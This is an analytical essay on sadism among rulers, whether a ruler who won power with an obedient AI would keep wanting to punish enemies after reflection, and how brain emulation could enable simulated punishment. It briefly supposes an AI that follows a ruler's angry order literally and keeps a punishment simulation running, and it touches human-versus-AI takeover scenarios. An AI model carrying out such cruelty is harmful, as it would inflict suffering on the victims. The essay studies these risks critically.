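The students in the first experiment thought it was a study of tolerance for difficult jobs. They could kill bugs, help the experimenter kill them, clean dirty toilets or endure pain from ice water. Anyone who chose killing got a converted coffee grinder and three live pill bugs, in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, but the machine made a convincing crunch. About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, and another 27% chose to help.

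Students with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose to kill bugs. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with roughly double the odds, after allowing for sex, fear of bugs and the other three dark traits. Among students with high scores, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose something else.

The link with task choice is shaky because it loses statistical significance when the analysis leaves out sex and fear of bugs. The students also picked their own tasks, so some of the pleasure may have come from getting the job they wanted.

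The second experiment is closer to punishing an enemy who can't fight back. Students played a reaction game against an opponent who did not exist. In each round they chose how loud a blast of noise the opponent would get if the student won, and they could see that the opponent always chose silence for them. Delivering the blast took no effort for 32 students, while the other 39 had to count letters in nonsense text each time they wanted to deliver one.

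When blasting the opponent with noise was easy, sadism and psychopathy both predicted stronger blasts. Sadists also tended to turn up the volume after seeing that the opponent would not retaliate. When blasting took work, sadism correlated at 0.40 with how often students did the work, and no other dark trait correlated above 0.22.

Buckels and colleagues concluded that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person, but their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The result for sadism came from fewer than forty students, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other dark traits (p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

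Still, the design is relevant because it tests whether people will do boring work to hurt a harmless stranger. A secure ruler who used computing power to punish a defeated enemy would also be giving something up to hurt someone who posed no threat. But a burst of noise is very mild, and none of these students had any power.

### How many people have these traits

There is no good estimate of how many people are sadists. *What is malevolence?* gathers the best available figures for related traits:

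| Trait and definition | People studied | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, by any of several measures | 11,497 adults in 16 Western samples | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by a checklist that stresses criminal behaviour | The same review | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, with at least one symptom causing problems | 43,093 American adults | 6.2% |
| The same disorder, with every counted symptom causing distress or problems | The same survey | 1.0% |
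| High "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense | Visitors to a research website | 3% |

The two narcissism figures come from the same people, but one is about a sixth of the other because it uses a stricter rule. Both rules would miss a ruler whose narcissism had never caused him any trouble. The psychopathy checklist could also miss a ruler who controls the courts, because he is unlikely to have a recent conviction.

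Milder ill will is common. In the survey of more than 37,000 people that asked about making others suffer, about 21% said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two. In a 2021 German survey, about 12% said they take revenge for a serious wrong. These answers, too, may reflect a grudge against a particular person.

Rulers also differ from the people in these studies. They are usually older than students, and malevolent behaviour tends to decline with age. They are mostly men, who scored about one standard deviation higher than women on the Short Dark Tetrad's sadism questions. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves, a level of sadism found in 1% of adults would be found in nearly 2% of men and fewer than 0.1% of women.

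Most of the prevalence data come from Western democracies. *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people in more democratic countries reported lower levels of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The Western figures may therefore underestimate how common these traits are in the countries where dictators usually come from. But living under a harsh government could also make people more callous, or more willing to admit that they are.

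### Rating rulers from a distance

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) is the largest comparison of autocrats with other leaders. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 leaders who competed in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. Nai and Toros classed 14 of them as having autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Trump, Erdoğan, Orbán, Duterte and Netanyahu. The scholars rated these 14 less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the others, and higher in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

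The study is evidence that experts see autocrats as vain, manipulative and callous. The experts did not rate sadism, so the study can't show whether any of these autocrats enjoys other people's pain.

The sample also covers only leaders who stood in elections, so it excludes hereditary dictators and heads of closed one-party states, who would have fewer people to stop them. The 14 leaders differed from one another. Putin, for example, scored relatively high on strategic planning, according to the University of Amsterdam (2020).

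The finding that autocrats are callous may be partly circular. A scholar who knows that a president has jailed journalists will probably rate him as callous, and jailing journalists is also a reason to class him as an autocrat. People also tend to explain behaviour by character when the situation explains it better. In a regime that expects its officials to torture dissidents, an order to torture someone is weaker evidence of a cruel personality than it would be in Denmark.

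Even people who know someone well are not very good at recognising these traits. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of 91 leaders of organisations in which the leaders' self-reported psychopathy correlated at only 0.26 with their subordinates' ratings. In another study, of 259 couples, women tended to underrate their partners' psychopathy and were least accurate about manipulation. Some of the disagreement may come from people misdescribing themselves. Even so, it is hard to be confident in ratings by scholars who have mostly never met the leader, though they do have a long public record to draw on.

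World leaders have also misjudged dictators they met in person. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman also had the impression that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann, who quote both men, add that such remarks may have been diplomatic.

Work on individual tyrants comes closer to measuring sadism. In 2007, Coolidge and Segal looked for personality disorders in Saddam Hussein and compared him with Hitler. *What is malevolence?* cites their study in a list of leaders whom researchers have described as sadistic. The list also includes Mao, Stalin and Kim Jong-il, and the paper cites a separate profile of Kim Jong Un. Other writers apply the term "malignant narcissism" to tyrants, meaning severe narcissism combined with antisocial behaviour, paranoia and sadism the person is comfortable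 with. Psychiatrists have largely ignored the concept.

Dictators are unlikely to give honest interviews, so any assessment of a dictator has to rely on exiles, former aides or biographers. There may be only a handful of these sources, and all of them know what he did. If they call him a sadist because of his crimes, that label is not an independent explanation of those crimes.

A comparison between Hitler and Saddam also includes no ordinary rulers. Researchers picked both men because they were notorious. To learn whether sadism is more common among dictators, they would have to assess milder autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or Juan Carlos of Spain, in the same way. Ideally, the raters would see evidence from before each man took power, with his name and later career removed.

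These studies show that some rulers looked like sadists to people who examined them. They give no usable estimate of how many rulers are.

### Whether enjoying harm helps anyone reach the top

Sadism could help someone gain power. Some research links it to a desire for dominance and status, and all four dark traits seem to go with wanting power. A sadist may also frighten rivals more than someone who is merely ruthless, because they can't expect a sadist to stop once he has what he wants. In a revolution or a civil war, that reputation might help him more than allies would.

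Some voters like leaders with dark traits, or at least don't mind them. UBC Magazine's *The “strongmen” who are breaking democracies* points out that voters have elected many leaders with autocratic tendencies, though such leaders tend to score high on dark traits and perform poorly. A study of candidates for German state parliaments found that they scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of the Dark Factor. That is a large gap, but the candidates rated themselves on only six questions, and their scores don't show how sadistic they are in particular.

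A counterargument is that sadism drives away allies a person needs to gain power. In the Short Dark Tetrad research, people with high sadism scores were more likely to report that others disliked them or that they were not close to their families. In Buckels and colleagues' noise experiment, sadism was also associated with lower conscientiousness, which is a handicap in almost any career. A person who puts effort into hurting harmless people also has less left for beating rivals.

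A German study of 1,526 adults split narcissism into admiration (charming people and seeking praise) and rivalry (putting others down). People high in admiration were slightly more likely to be supervising others two years later, but people high in rivalry were not. If sadism resembles rivalry more than admiration, it may do little by itself for a career, at least in ordinary jobs.

But the effect could depend on who decides promotions. In a study of corporate psychopaths, subordinates gave them poor reviews, while supervisors sometimes rated them highly and saw them as good communicators. A party boss who promotes officials may never hear what their staff think of them. Voters and colleagues have more chances to punish a candidate who enjoys humiliating people, if they notice it.

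Comparing self-made dictators with hereditary rulers could test whether competition for power selects for dark traits. Althaus and Baumann note that hereditary rulers should be about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, since they did not have to compete. If self-made dictators turned out to be sadists much more often than kings who ruled under similar conditions, that would be good evidence of selection. The comparison would need care, because dark traits are partly heritable and a sadist who founds a dynasty may pass them on, and because some princes competed with their brothers for the throne.

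On present evidence, sadism by itself probably does little to help someone gain power, and it may hinder them where other people can see it and act on it.

### What power does to people who have it

Rulers may also become crueller after taking office. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and that most people who reach the top of an autocratic regime might therefore become more malevolent. Some of the research they cite is about corruption among leaders, which is only indirect evidence about sadism because a leader can steal without enjoying anyone's pain.

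Exposure to suffering might make people more sadistic. In one study, people reported more sadism after looking at pictures of injuries, and in another, repeated exposure to violent video games predicted later sadism. Buhler thinks exposure may reduce people's empathy or teach them to enjoy cruelty. A dictator who reads interrogation reports every morning gets far more exposure than anyone in these studies. Some psychologists have suggested that sadistic behaviour could be addictive, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

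Power might instead reveal traits that rulers already had. A president can act on sadistic fantasies that a clerk would have to keep to himself. From the outside, this looks the same as power corrupting someone, and only measuring the same people before and after they took power could distinguish the two.

### From a rare trait to a share of rulers

Suppose that 1% of people are highly sadistic and that this makes them ten times as likely to become rulers. In a population of a million, 10,000 people are highly sadistic and 990,000 are not. If one in 10,000 of those who are not becomes a ruler, that is 99 people. One in 1,000 of the highly sadistic people also becomes a ruler, which adds 10. So 10 of the 109 rulers, or about 9%, are highly sadistic.

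If a share p of the population has the trait and it multiplies the chance of ruling by k, the share of rulers who have it is kp / (kp + 1 − p). The table shows the result for different assumptions, including one in which the trait halves the chance of ruling.

| Share of population with the trait | k = ½ | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
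| 5% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 61.2% |

A multiplier of two is plausible. If nearly all rulers and nearly all highly sadistic people are men, that alone would make rulers almost twice as likely as the general population to be highly sadistic, even without any selection for cruelty.

The best clue about larger multipliers comes from research on psychopathy. The review behind the 4.5% figure found a rate of 12.9% in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives, or about three times the odds. Two stages of selection that strong would give politicians a multiplier of about ten, and three stages would give them about thirty. But nobody has shown that the effect repeats at each stage, and sadism may help people advance less than psychopathy does.

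If 1% of people have a trait, it seems reasonable to guess that 2% to 10% of rulers have it. *What is malevolence?* suggests that places like North Korea might select for malevolence so strongly that its rate in the population hardly matters. For example, if people with the trait were 1,000 times as likely as others to become rulers, 91% of rulers would have it.

Even a small share of sadists matters when there are many rulers. If each of ten unrelated rulers has a 2% chance of being a sadist, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is. At 9.2% each, the chance rises to 62%.

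Corruption by power would add to these figures. If 5% of the rulers who started out without the trait developed it in office, the total would rise from 9.2% to 13.7% with a multiplier of ten, and from 2.0% to 6.9% with a multiplier of two. So if selection is weak, most sadistic rulers could have become sadists after taking power.

None of these are estimates of how many rulers would build a punishment simulation. Someone in the top 1% for sadism may bully his staff and enjoy a rival's disgrace without wanting to torture anyone for a century. The share who would want that must be smaller, and there is no survey to estimate it from.

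### Tests that nobody could fake

Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop measures of malevolence that a clever person can't cheat. They hope institutions will use these measures to screen candidates for very powerful positions, much as governments now vet applicants for security clearances.

Reports from former colleagues, spouses and friends would be harder to fake than a questionnaire. But the candidate may have charmed or bribed some of them, and the couples study suggests that even an honest partner can miss manipulation. A commenter on *What is malevolence?* recommended a procedure in which an assessor sorts cards describing a person into a fixed order. This makes it harder to rate someone badly on everything out of general dislike, but the assessor still needs to know the person well.

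Brain scans might work better in principle. They could perhaps detect pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone watches another person in pain. But researchers need confirmed examples to train such a test, and the easiest to find are diagnosed psychopaths, many of them in prison. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who never get caught, and their brains may look different. The test could also flag people who are callous but not sadistic.

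Even a good test for a rare trait would make many mistakes. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, both for people with the trait and for people without it. Among 1,000 rulers, of whom 92 are sadists, it would identify 83 of the sadists and miss 9. It would also wrongly flag 91 of the other 908, so more than half of the rulers flagged would not be sadists. In the general population, where 1% have the trait, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would not have it. A positive result might justify a closer investigation, but it would be a poor reason to bar someone from office. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that governments could also use such a test to brand their opponents as psychopaths.

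A sitting dictator could refuse to take a test for dark traits, or choose who scored it. Testing could help only before he took power, while other people still had a say in his career. A company's board can require a test from candidates for chief executive, and a party can require one from its nominees. Althaus and Baumann argue that candidates for very powerful positions have a reason to cooperate because they want to seem trustworthy. Voters could treat a refusal as a bad sign, as some do when a politician withholds his tax returns.

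People also have to act on a test's result. In January 1923, Lenin dictated a note saying that Stalin was too rude to be general secretary and that the party should find a way to remove him. Party leaders knew of the note the following year but kept him. They had worked with Stalin for years and had their own reasons for wanting him to stay, so they might have dismissed an objective test as well. Althaus and Baumann could answer that such a test would have been harder to dismiss than one sick man's opinion.

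## Whether the wish to punish would survive victory and reflection

The party kept Stalin in office, and he ruled until he died. Suppose a man like him won outright, with an obedient AI to protect him and no rival left to fear. That leaves three questions: whether he would ever examine his hatred of his old enemies, whether he would keep it if he did, and whether any hatred that remained would grow with the resources he could spend on it. Much of the argument in the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* comes from people answering different ones.

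### What extrapolated volition is

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition as a way to decide what a very advanced AI should do. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he would change three things about a person before asking what he wants:

- *Knowledge.* He has more true beliefs, including beliefs about what his choices would lead to.
- *Arguments.* He considers more of them and judges them better.
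- *Self-knowledge.* He sees his own motives clearly and has somewhat more control over them.

In one of Arbital's examples, you want revenge on the Capulet family, but you might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. In another, you campaign against green shoes and believe you do it out of goodness. If you saw a printout of your emotions, you would notice a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and you would change your mind.

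In the first example the wish depends on a mistake about consequences, and in the second on a mistake about motives. A man who already knows that revenge harms civilisations and that he is bitter may still want his enemy to suffer. More facts might not change him, and the definition does not guarantee that he ends up kind. Arbital also notes that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. In someone with an old grudge, the vengeful part might take control.

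Yudkowsky's full proposal covers everyone alive, and the AI would act where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. "Coherent" refers to this agreement, so Putin alone has only an extrapolated volition. Including everyone should reduce the influence of one man's hatred, but the result depends heavily on how people's wishes are combined. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one method, in which representatives bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree.

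Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If a heaven counts as +1 and an empty future as 0, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. That is slightly worse than an empty future, so the majority would give the 1% almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to use the method. The flaw matters only if some people would still want a hell after extrapolation.

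### Whether he would reflect at all

Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter, thought there was a good chance that Putin would not use new technology to reflect deeply. One tentative version of this doubt was that people dislike changing their minds and may not listen to an AI whose advice contradicts their convictions or implies that they are bad.

Habryka had trouble imagining that the wish to punish would survive, at least in Putin. He argued that Putin understands the value of intelligence and information and probably doesn't want to die, so he would have centuries to improve himself as slowly as he liked. Habryka thought Putin would never want to become dumber, and would have to make an effort to stay the same for that long.

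A commenter replied that Putin could become far more intelligent and better informed without ever reviewing his values, and that he might even lock them in, since doing so is rational by his current values. This seems right, because a general can learn everything about his enemy's supply lines without asking whether he should be fighting the war. Habryka's arguments are good reasons to expect a cleverer ruler but weaker reasons to expect one who questions what he wants.

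Another commenter doubted that competence implies wisdom, because many people who were good at gaining power have been awful at philosophy and uninterested in other people's welfare. Some people have no interest in this kind of thinking, in Switzerland as much as in Russia. Someone also suggested that narcissists find reflection painful and would instead seek ever more extravagant admiration. Nobody in the thread offered data for any of these claims.

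Althaus thinks some fanatics would refuse to reflect because they would decide that giving up their beliefs is the greatest possible evil, and would use their AI to make reality match those beliefs. He quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, imagines someone building an AI to promote their own religion and not wanting it to question or revise that religion.

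Habryka expects almost everyone with an intact mind to prefer true beliefs, at least on questions that matter for the future, because false ones do so much damage. He suggested a survey to check this. The survey would be worth running, but fanatics would probably also say they want true beliefs, since they think they have them. It would be better to ask them whether they would let an AI they trusted show them the evidence against their faith.

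Even a ruler who is not a fanatic might protect his values from change. In a later discussion in May 2026, one participant called locking in one's values "a very weird move" that few people would make, especially with a superintelligent adviser to warn them. Another said he would want some protection himself. If his future self had filled the universe with torture chambers, he would want his mind reset to its present state so he could work out what had gone wrong. They also discussed trying each change in values for a while and letting the earlier self decide whether to keep it.

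These precautions are sensible for a decent person, who could otherwise become monstrous through many small steps that each looked reasonable. They would also help a hater keep his hatred. If he tried being more forgiving for a month, his earlier self would read the record, see that he had been about to let his enemy go, and cancel the change.

### Whether hatred would survive it

If he did reflect, much would depend on the reasons for his hatred. A ruler who believed a minister had betrayed him might lose interest in punishing him after learning that the minister had been loyal. But the ruler might have come to enjoy the hatred for other reasons. In the May discussion, one person suggested that an all-knowing Hitler would know his reasons for hating Jews were false and might still hate them because he liked feeling superior. Another replied that superiority is also a factual claim, and that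 Hitler could find out it was wrong.

The same problem comes up with belief in hell. Habryka thinks it would take extraordinary commitment to go on believing in divine punishment while knowing everything there is to know. The reply was that a zealot may have come to want people in hell because it fits his picture of a just world, rather than because God wants it, so he could stop believing in God and still want them there. Another, more pessimistic commenter argued that a ruler whose AI remakes the universe has in effect become a god, so he needs only to believe that a god may send people to hell.

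The simplest moral convictions may be the hardest to argue with because they depend least on facts. A ruler who thinks "He poisoned my dog, so he must suffer" could be wrong about the poisoning, but one who thinks "A traitor must suffer" about a man who really is a traitor has made no factual error. He might still reject that conviction after thinking about mercy or about what made the man a traitor. That would be a change in his values, though, and the optimistic examples of extrapolation are mostly about correcting mistakes.

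Rulers also pick up values on the way to power. One commenter suspected that people who need to be ruthless often come to value ruthlessness and would defend it after they no longer needed it. Habryka replied that ordinary moral reflection works against this, since people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone otherwise, and try not to care about things for accidental reasons. Such reflection might change a politician who had been ruthless for two years, but after thirty years ruthlessness could be most of his character.

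#### The pleasure of domination

Habryka describes a Putin who wants adoration and respect. Thane Ruthenis objected in a comment that some people would rather be feared, and also said that many people like having some group that everybody is allowed to be cruel to. In a world arranged to suit them, that group would be made to suffer deliberately. Ruthenis was unsure how much of this would remain if such people became wiser, but thought Putin with AGI would be worse than extinction.

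A second commenter said he knew many such people, especially winners of scholarships that select for "leadership potential", who brag about being "cold-blooded killers" in offices and amateur sport. But bragging about a tennis match is very different from wanting a prisoner to suffer, and most such people would presumably be horrified by the comparison.

Habryka agreed that many people enjoy exerting power over others and care little about them. He thought such a ruler might keep some people around to terrorise, but probably not many, and that a mind designed to be terrorised might not suffer. He also did not accept that cruelty would last just because it is common, since people can reliably discard even ordinary parts of human nature when they think about them.

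One of the more hopeful suggestions was that a sadist wants a feeling, which an AI could give him, even more strongly, without a victim. The commenter who made it proposed asking whether you would still want something if it stopped feeling good. Most people stop watching a film they aren't enjoying, but parents keep looking after a child even when the work is miserable. He thought lording it over others was more like watching a film, though he would rather not bet the fate of the world on that.

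Habryka himself gave the reason for doubting this. He said that any preference can be redescribed as a wish for the feeling of having it satisfied, but that most people would not choose to live on artificial feelings. If that is true of people who want friends, it could also be true of people who want victims. The experiments in which sadists cared whether the victim was really suffering support this only weakly, because they concern what gives sadists pleasure, and nobody knows whether a sadist would keep going once the pleasure had stopped. Someone who punishes because he thinks it is right clearly might keep going, since he may never have enjoyed it.

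#### A hater who does not want to be cured

One commenter described a ruler whose hatred of Bob, the enemy in Habryka's example, works like a compulsion. Habryka thought this looked like a dysfunctional loop, not something a person would endorse. He said hatred is mostly instinctive, and took this as evidence that it would change a great deal once someone had plenty of everything and time to think. The commenter accepted that some people would recognise the pattern, be glad to be rid of it, and respond to something like therapy.

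In the commenter's account, others would regard the hatred as part of themselves. Such a ruler could think clearly about Bob and realise that letting go of his hatred would leave Bob in less pain. He doesn't want that, so he would arrange his reflection to keep the hatred fixed.

Althaus makes the same distinction about dark traits in general. Some people who have them would remove them if they could, while others see empathy as a weakness. He does not know how many people are in each group. This is probably the most useful thing to measure here, and researchers could do it without studying dictators. They could ask people with high sadism scores whether they would take a harmless pill that made them kinder. The answers would be hypothetical, but still better evidence than the guesses in the thread.

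One commenter gave an optimistic account of hatred, tracing much of it to feeling unsafe or to a sense of worth that suffers whenever someone else does well. A ruler who was finally safe and understood himself might then stop hating. The commenter did not claim this would work for everyone, and thought it depended on which kinds of understanding grew and in what order. Someone replied that none of this applies to most psychopaths, who are disproportionately common in high positions.

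If the order matters, somebody has to choose it. A ruler could ask his AI to explain physics and medicine for a century before it mentioned his enemies, or tell it never to mention them. One commenter complained that nobody can say how anyone's extrapolation would turn out until someone defines the process exactly. Even with a good definition, someone would have to persuade the ruler to use it instead of a version he liked better.

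### Whether it would grow with his resources

Habryka thinks a vengeful ruler would probably stop at Bob and his other existing enemies. The commenter who described compulsive hatred thought the ruler might never stop. In this account, the thought of Bob is so infuriating that the ruler needs to hurt him more, however much Bob is already suffering. Each new cruelty relieves the fury only briefly because it doesn't remove the cause. Once Bob cannot suffer any more, only making another Bob still feels like hurting him more.

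This doesn't depend on whether the copies are really Bob, but it does require an AI that obeys a man in a rage. Habryka's AI would not grant every literal wish, and he thinks instinctive desires are very unlikely to be carried out on a large scale. A different AI might follow a single angry order exactly, and the simulation could keep running after the ruler had calmed down and forgotten about it.

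Sadists might want more for another reason. One commenter argued that people who enjoy torture would find beauty and depth in it, as other people do in art, so they would want new kinds and would not be satisfied with a few old prisoners on Earth. In reply, Habryka conceded the exception for rulers who want torture for its own sake.

Another objection was that Habryka treats good and bad wishes unequally. He expects a ruler to act on a wish for other people's happiness across the whole universe, but on a wish for their submission only at a small scale. He partly answers this elsewhere in the thread by saying that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, which alone would eventually fill the universe. People do not usually want their enemies to multiply. Treating the two wishes unequally is therefore reasonable for most people, but not for a sadist, who might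 want more and more victims.

Two hypothetical rulers show how much this matters. The first wants to punish 1,000 enemies and no more, while the second always spends a millionth of his computing power on punishment. If each has enough computing power for a billion minds, both hold 1,000 prisoners, and an observer could not tell which of them would punish more people if he had more computing power. With enough for a billion billion minds, the first still holds 1,000 prisoners and the second holds a trillion.

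A selfish ruler could also create a terrible future with few victims. In one reply to Habryka, a hypothetical dictator has no interest in filling the universe, stores nearly everything he owns to prolong his own life, and keeps a small circle of people at his mercy. The cruelty would be too small in scale to count as an s-risk in Sotala and Gloor's sense, but hardly anyone else would exist whose good life could offset it.

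### Rulers who had already won

The commenter who described compulsive hatred also claimed that Stalin and the Kims became much more brutal and weird once the checks on them disappeared. The commenter gave no evidence, but the claim can be compared with Stalin's record.

Stalin had beaten his main rivals in the party by the end of 1929, but his worst campaigns, including the mass shootings of 1937 and 1938, came later. So winning the leadership did not make him gentler. However, he may not have thought he had won. Gregory and colleagues list 1937 among his periods of high insecurity, and he expected a war.

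A better test is what Stalin did after 1945, when Germany had lost and his prestige was at its height. His police never again shot nearly as many people as in 1937–38. But by the early 1950s the camps held more prisoners than before the war. In 1950 the regime shot several leading officials connected with Leningrad. When he died in 1953, his police were holding a group of doctors on an invented charge of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. His successors dropped the case within weeks.

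The killing fell a great deal when the threat did, as the survival argument predicts, but other cruelty continued. Stalin was still not secure, however. He was old, surrounded by men who might succeed him, and facing an America with nuclear weapons, so a defender of Habryka could attribute Stalin's entire late record to fear. His treatment of Trotsky, the rival he hated most, is stronger evidence. One of Stalin's agents murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. Stalin seems to have wanted him dead, not alive and in pain, though bringing him back to a Moscow prison would have been difficult.

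After Franco won the Spanish Civil War in 1939, his regime executed tens of thousands of people from the losing side, but executions became much rarer over the following decade. Victory can increase punishment at first because the winner can now reach his enemies. The later decline in Spain is somewhat reassuring, but a ruler who could build punishment simulations might do so in the first year, and they could keep running after his anger faded.

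Hereditary rulers might be better examples of security, since many of them never had to fight for the throne. One participant in the May discussion considered some who had lived fairly free of pressure. He judged that about half became pretty good rulers, while the rest fell under the influence of the nobles around them and neglected everybody else. He did not name the kings, and another participant pointed out that "the king is just, but his advisers deceive him" is a popular story whether or not it is true. Even if his count was fair, neglecting peasants is a sign of callousness, which gives a ruler little reason to build a punishment simulation.

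No ruler in these cases was as safe as the one Habryka imagines, since all of them could die and nearly all could lose power. The record is therefore much better evidence about partly secure rulers than about a ruler with an obedient AI. One commenter thought that a Putin who no longer had to watch his subordinates might find the sudden freedom overwhelming, even painful, like someone on a first silent meditation retreat, but no one knows what he would do next.

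### Guesses about how many would keep it

Habryka guessed a 3% chance that Putin has an active preference for torture. A participant in the May discussion gave a 10% chance to a broader claim, that an all-powerful ruler would have more sadism than empathy. He started from a guess that about 1% of people are like this when they are not under pressure, and raised it because psychopaths seem to be overrepresented in power. Going from 1% to 10% requires such people to be about eleven times as likely as others to become that ruler, and there is little evidence that sadism helps anyone that much.

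The guess might also be too low because of who would take over the world. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note from Forethought, points out that people willing to do so are more likely than a random person to have dark traits. The note adds that humans may be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for AI.

Neither figure is the chance that a ruler would go on wanting to punish. Suppose a share *r* of the rulers who want to punish at the moment of victory reflect seriously, and the wish survives in a share *s* of those who do. If the wish fades only through serious reflection, the share who still want to punish is 1 − *r* + *rs*.

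Suppose *r* is one half and *s* is one tenth, so that half the rulers reflect and reflection cures nine in ten of those who do. Then 55% of the rulers who wanted to punish still do. If reflection cured everyone who tried it, the figure would fall only to 50%, but if nine in ten rulers reflected and the cure rate stayed the same, it would fall to 19%. With these invented numbers, whether rulers reflect matters much more than how well reflection works. The formula also assumes that a hateful ruler who reflects is no harder to cure than the average, and that the most hateful are as willing to try as the rest, although a ruler who wants to be sure that Bob is never released has an obvious reason not to try.

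## How a grievance could become a simulated punishment

A ruler who still wanted revenge after he had won would need six things to punish an enemy in a simulation: a grievance, a named target, a simulated mind to represent that target, an order to punish it, an AI that carries out the order, and a situation in which nobody could stop him. Grievances, lists of enemies and cruel orders are common today, but neither people nor AI systems can yet make such a mind.

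### From a grievance to a name

A ruler may blame a defeat on traitors before he knows of any. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, fanatics often blame one group for nearly all their problems. Somebody then has to list the people to be punished. Police forces have long compiled such lists from informers and card files, and the people on them may have done nothing. Sotala and Gloor mention Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished its members for "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture.

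Police need little more than a name and an address to arrest someone. Technicians trying to simulate a dead or absent person would also want letters, recordings and interrogation transcripts. Many states already collect such material, but whether it could ever be enough to make a mind is speculation.

### Four kinds of victim

| Victim | What the regime would need | Who the victim would be |
|---|---|---|
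| A living enemy whom it scans | The enemy in custody and a complete scan of his brain | A copy with the enemy's memories |
| A dead enemy whom it rebuilds from records | Letters, recordings and other people's memories of him | At best a lookalike |
| Relatives, or further copies | The relatives in custody, or one finished scan | People who did nothing, or the same copy again |
| Invented offenders | Any working design for a conscious mind | Nobody who ever lived |

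Scanning a living enemy's brain in enough detail to simulate him would probably kill him. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers map a brain's wiring by preserving it with chemicals, cutting it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and imaging every slice. Scanners that work on living people are far too coarse for this, and physical limits may keep them that way.

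Because scanning would destroy the brain, an avenger who held his enemy prisoner would have to kill him to copy him. If the avenger thought the copy was a new person, he would have let his enemy off with a quick death. He would also get only one attempt, even if the scan missed something important. Sotala and Gloor describe an alternative, in which future medicine keeps prisoners alive indefinitely. A ruler who cared about punishing the right person would probably prefer this to copying a living captive, even though a living captive would give the best copy.

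A dead enemy whose brain the regime preserved in time belongs with the first kind, since the scan requires a dead brain. For the rest, the regime would have only records. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up, because the diary contains far too little information to determine what her brain was like. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

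An imitation trained on the dead man's diaries might feel nothing. But technicians could start with a working emulation of somebody else and adjust it until it talked like him. If the adjusted emulation was conscious, it would be an innocent person, though it might believe that it was the dead man and remember crimes it had never committed.

The regime would also have to scan relatives, with the same difficulties. Copying a mind it already had would be much easier, because each copy would need only more computing. A regime that has punished whole families would not need a new principle to punish simulated relatives or copies.

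Simulating an invented offender requires no scan or records of a real person, so invented offenders could come before copies of real people if anyone learns to make conscious software. Sotala and Gloor imagine war games full of conscious characters who exist only so that players can hurt them. A ruler with a grievance would have little reason to create invented offenders, since they never wronged him. They would suit officials who have to keep finding culprits, or a public that enjoys seeing traitors punished.

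### Whether the avenger would care who it was

Suppose a general dies in exile, and the ruler he betrayed has a simulation of him built from 400 letters. The simulation writes like the general and insults the ruler as he did. If the ruler tested it by asking what the two men said to each other on the night before they quarrelled, it would have to guess, because neither of them ever wrote that down.

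A ruler who hated a particular general might lose interest in punishing a simulation of him after deciding that it was not really him. A ruler who only wanted to hear the general beg would never ask whether it was. A sadist would care whether the simulated prisoner suffered, but perhaps not who the prisoner was.

A retributivist should object on his own principles to punishing the rebuilt general, because it did not commit the treason. A scanned enemy is a harder case, because the copy remembers the treason and might do it again. If guilt goes with memory and character, every copy is guilty, and copying one traitor could produce a million people who deserve to suffer. No copy deserves punishment if guilt belongs only to the man who acted. Traditional theorists of punishment did not have to settle this question, so a regime could adopt whichever answer it liked. Past regimes punished babies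 and corpses, which suggests that some would punish a simulation even if it was not quite the same person as the offender.

### How far brain emulation has got

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring and the rules by which its cells respond and change. Scientists have complete maps only for very small animals, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. They have known the wiring of *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons, for nearly forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully. They have also mapped the fruit fly's brain, and models based on that map predict how some of its circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

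The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, of which people had fully checked 104 when the researchers released the data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main barrier to brain emulation is a lack of such data, not of hardware.

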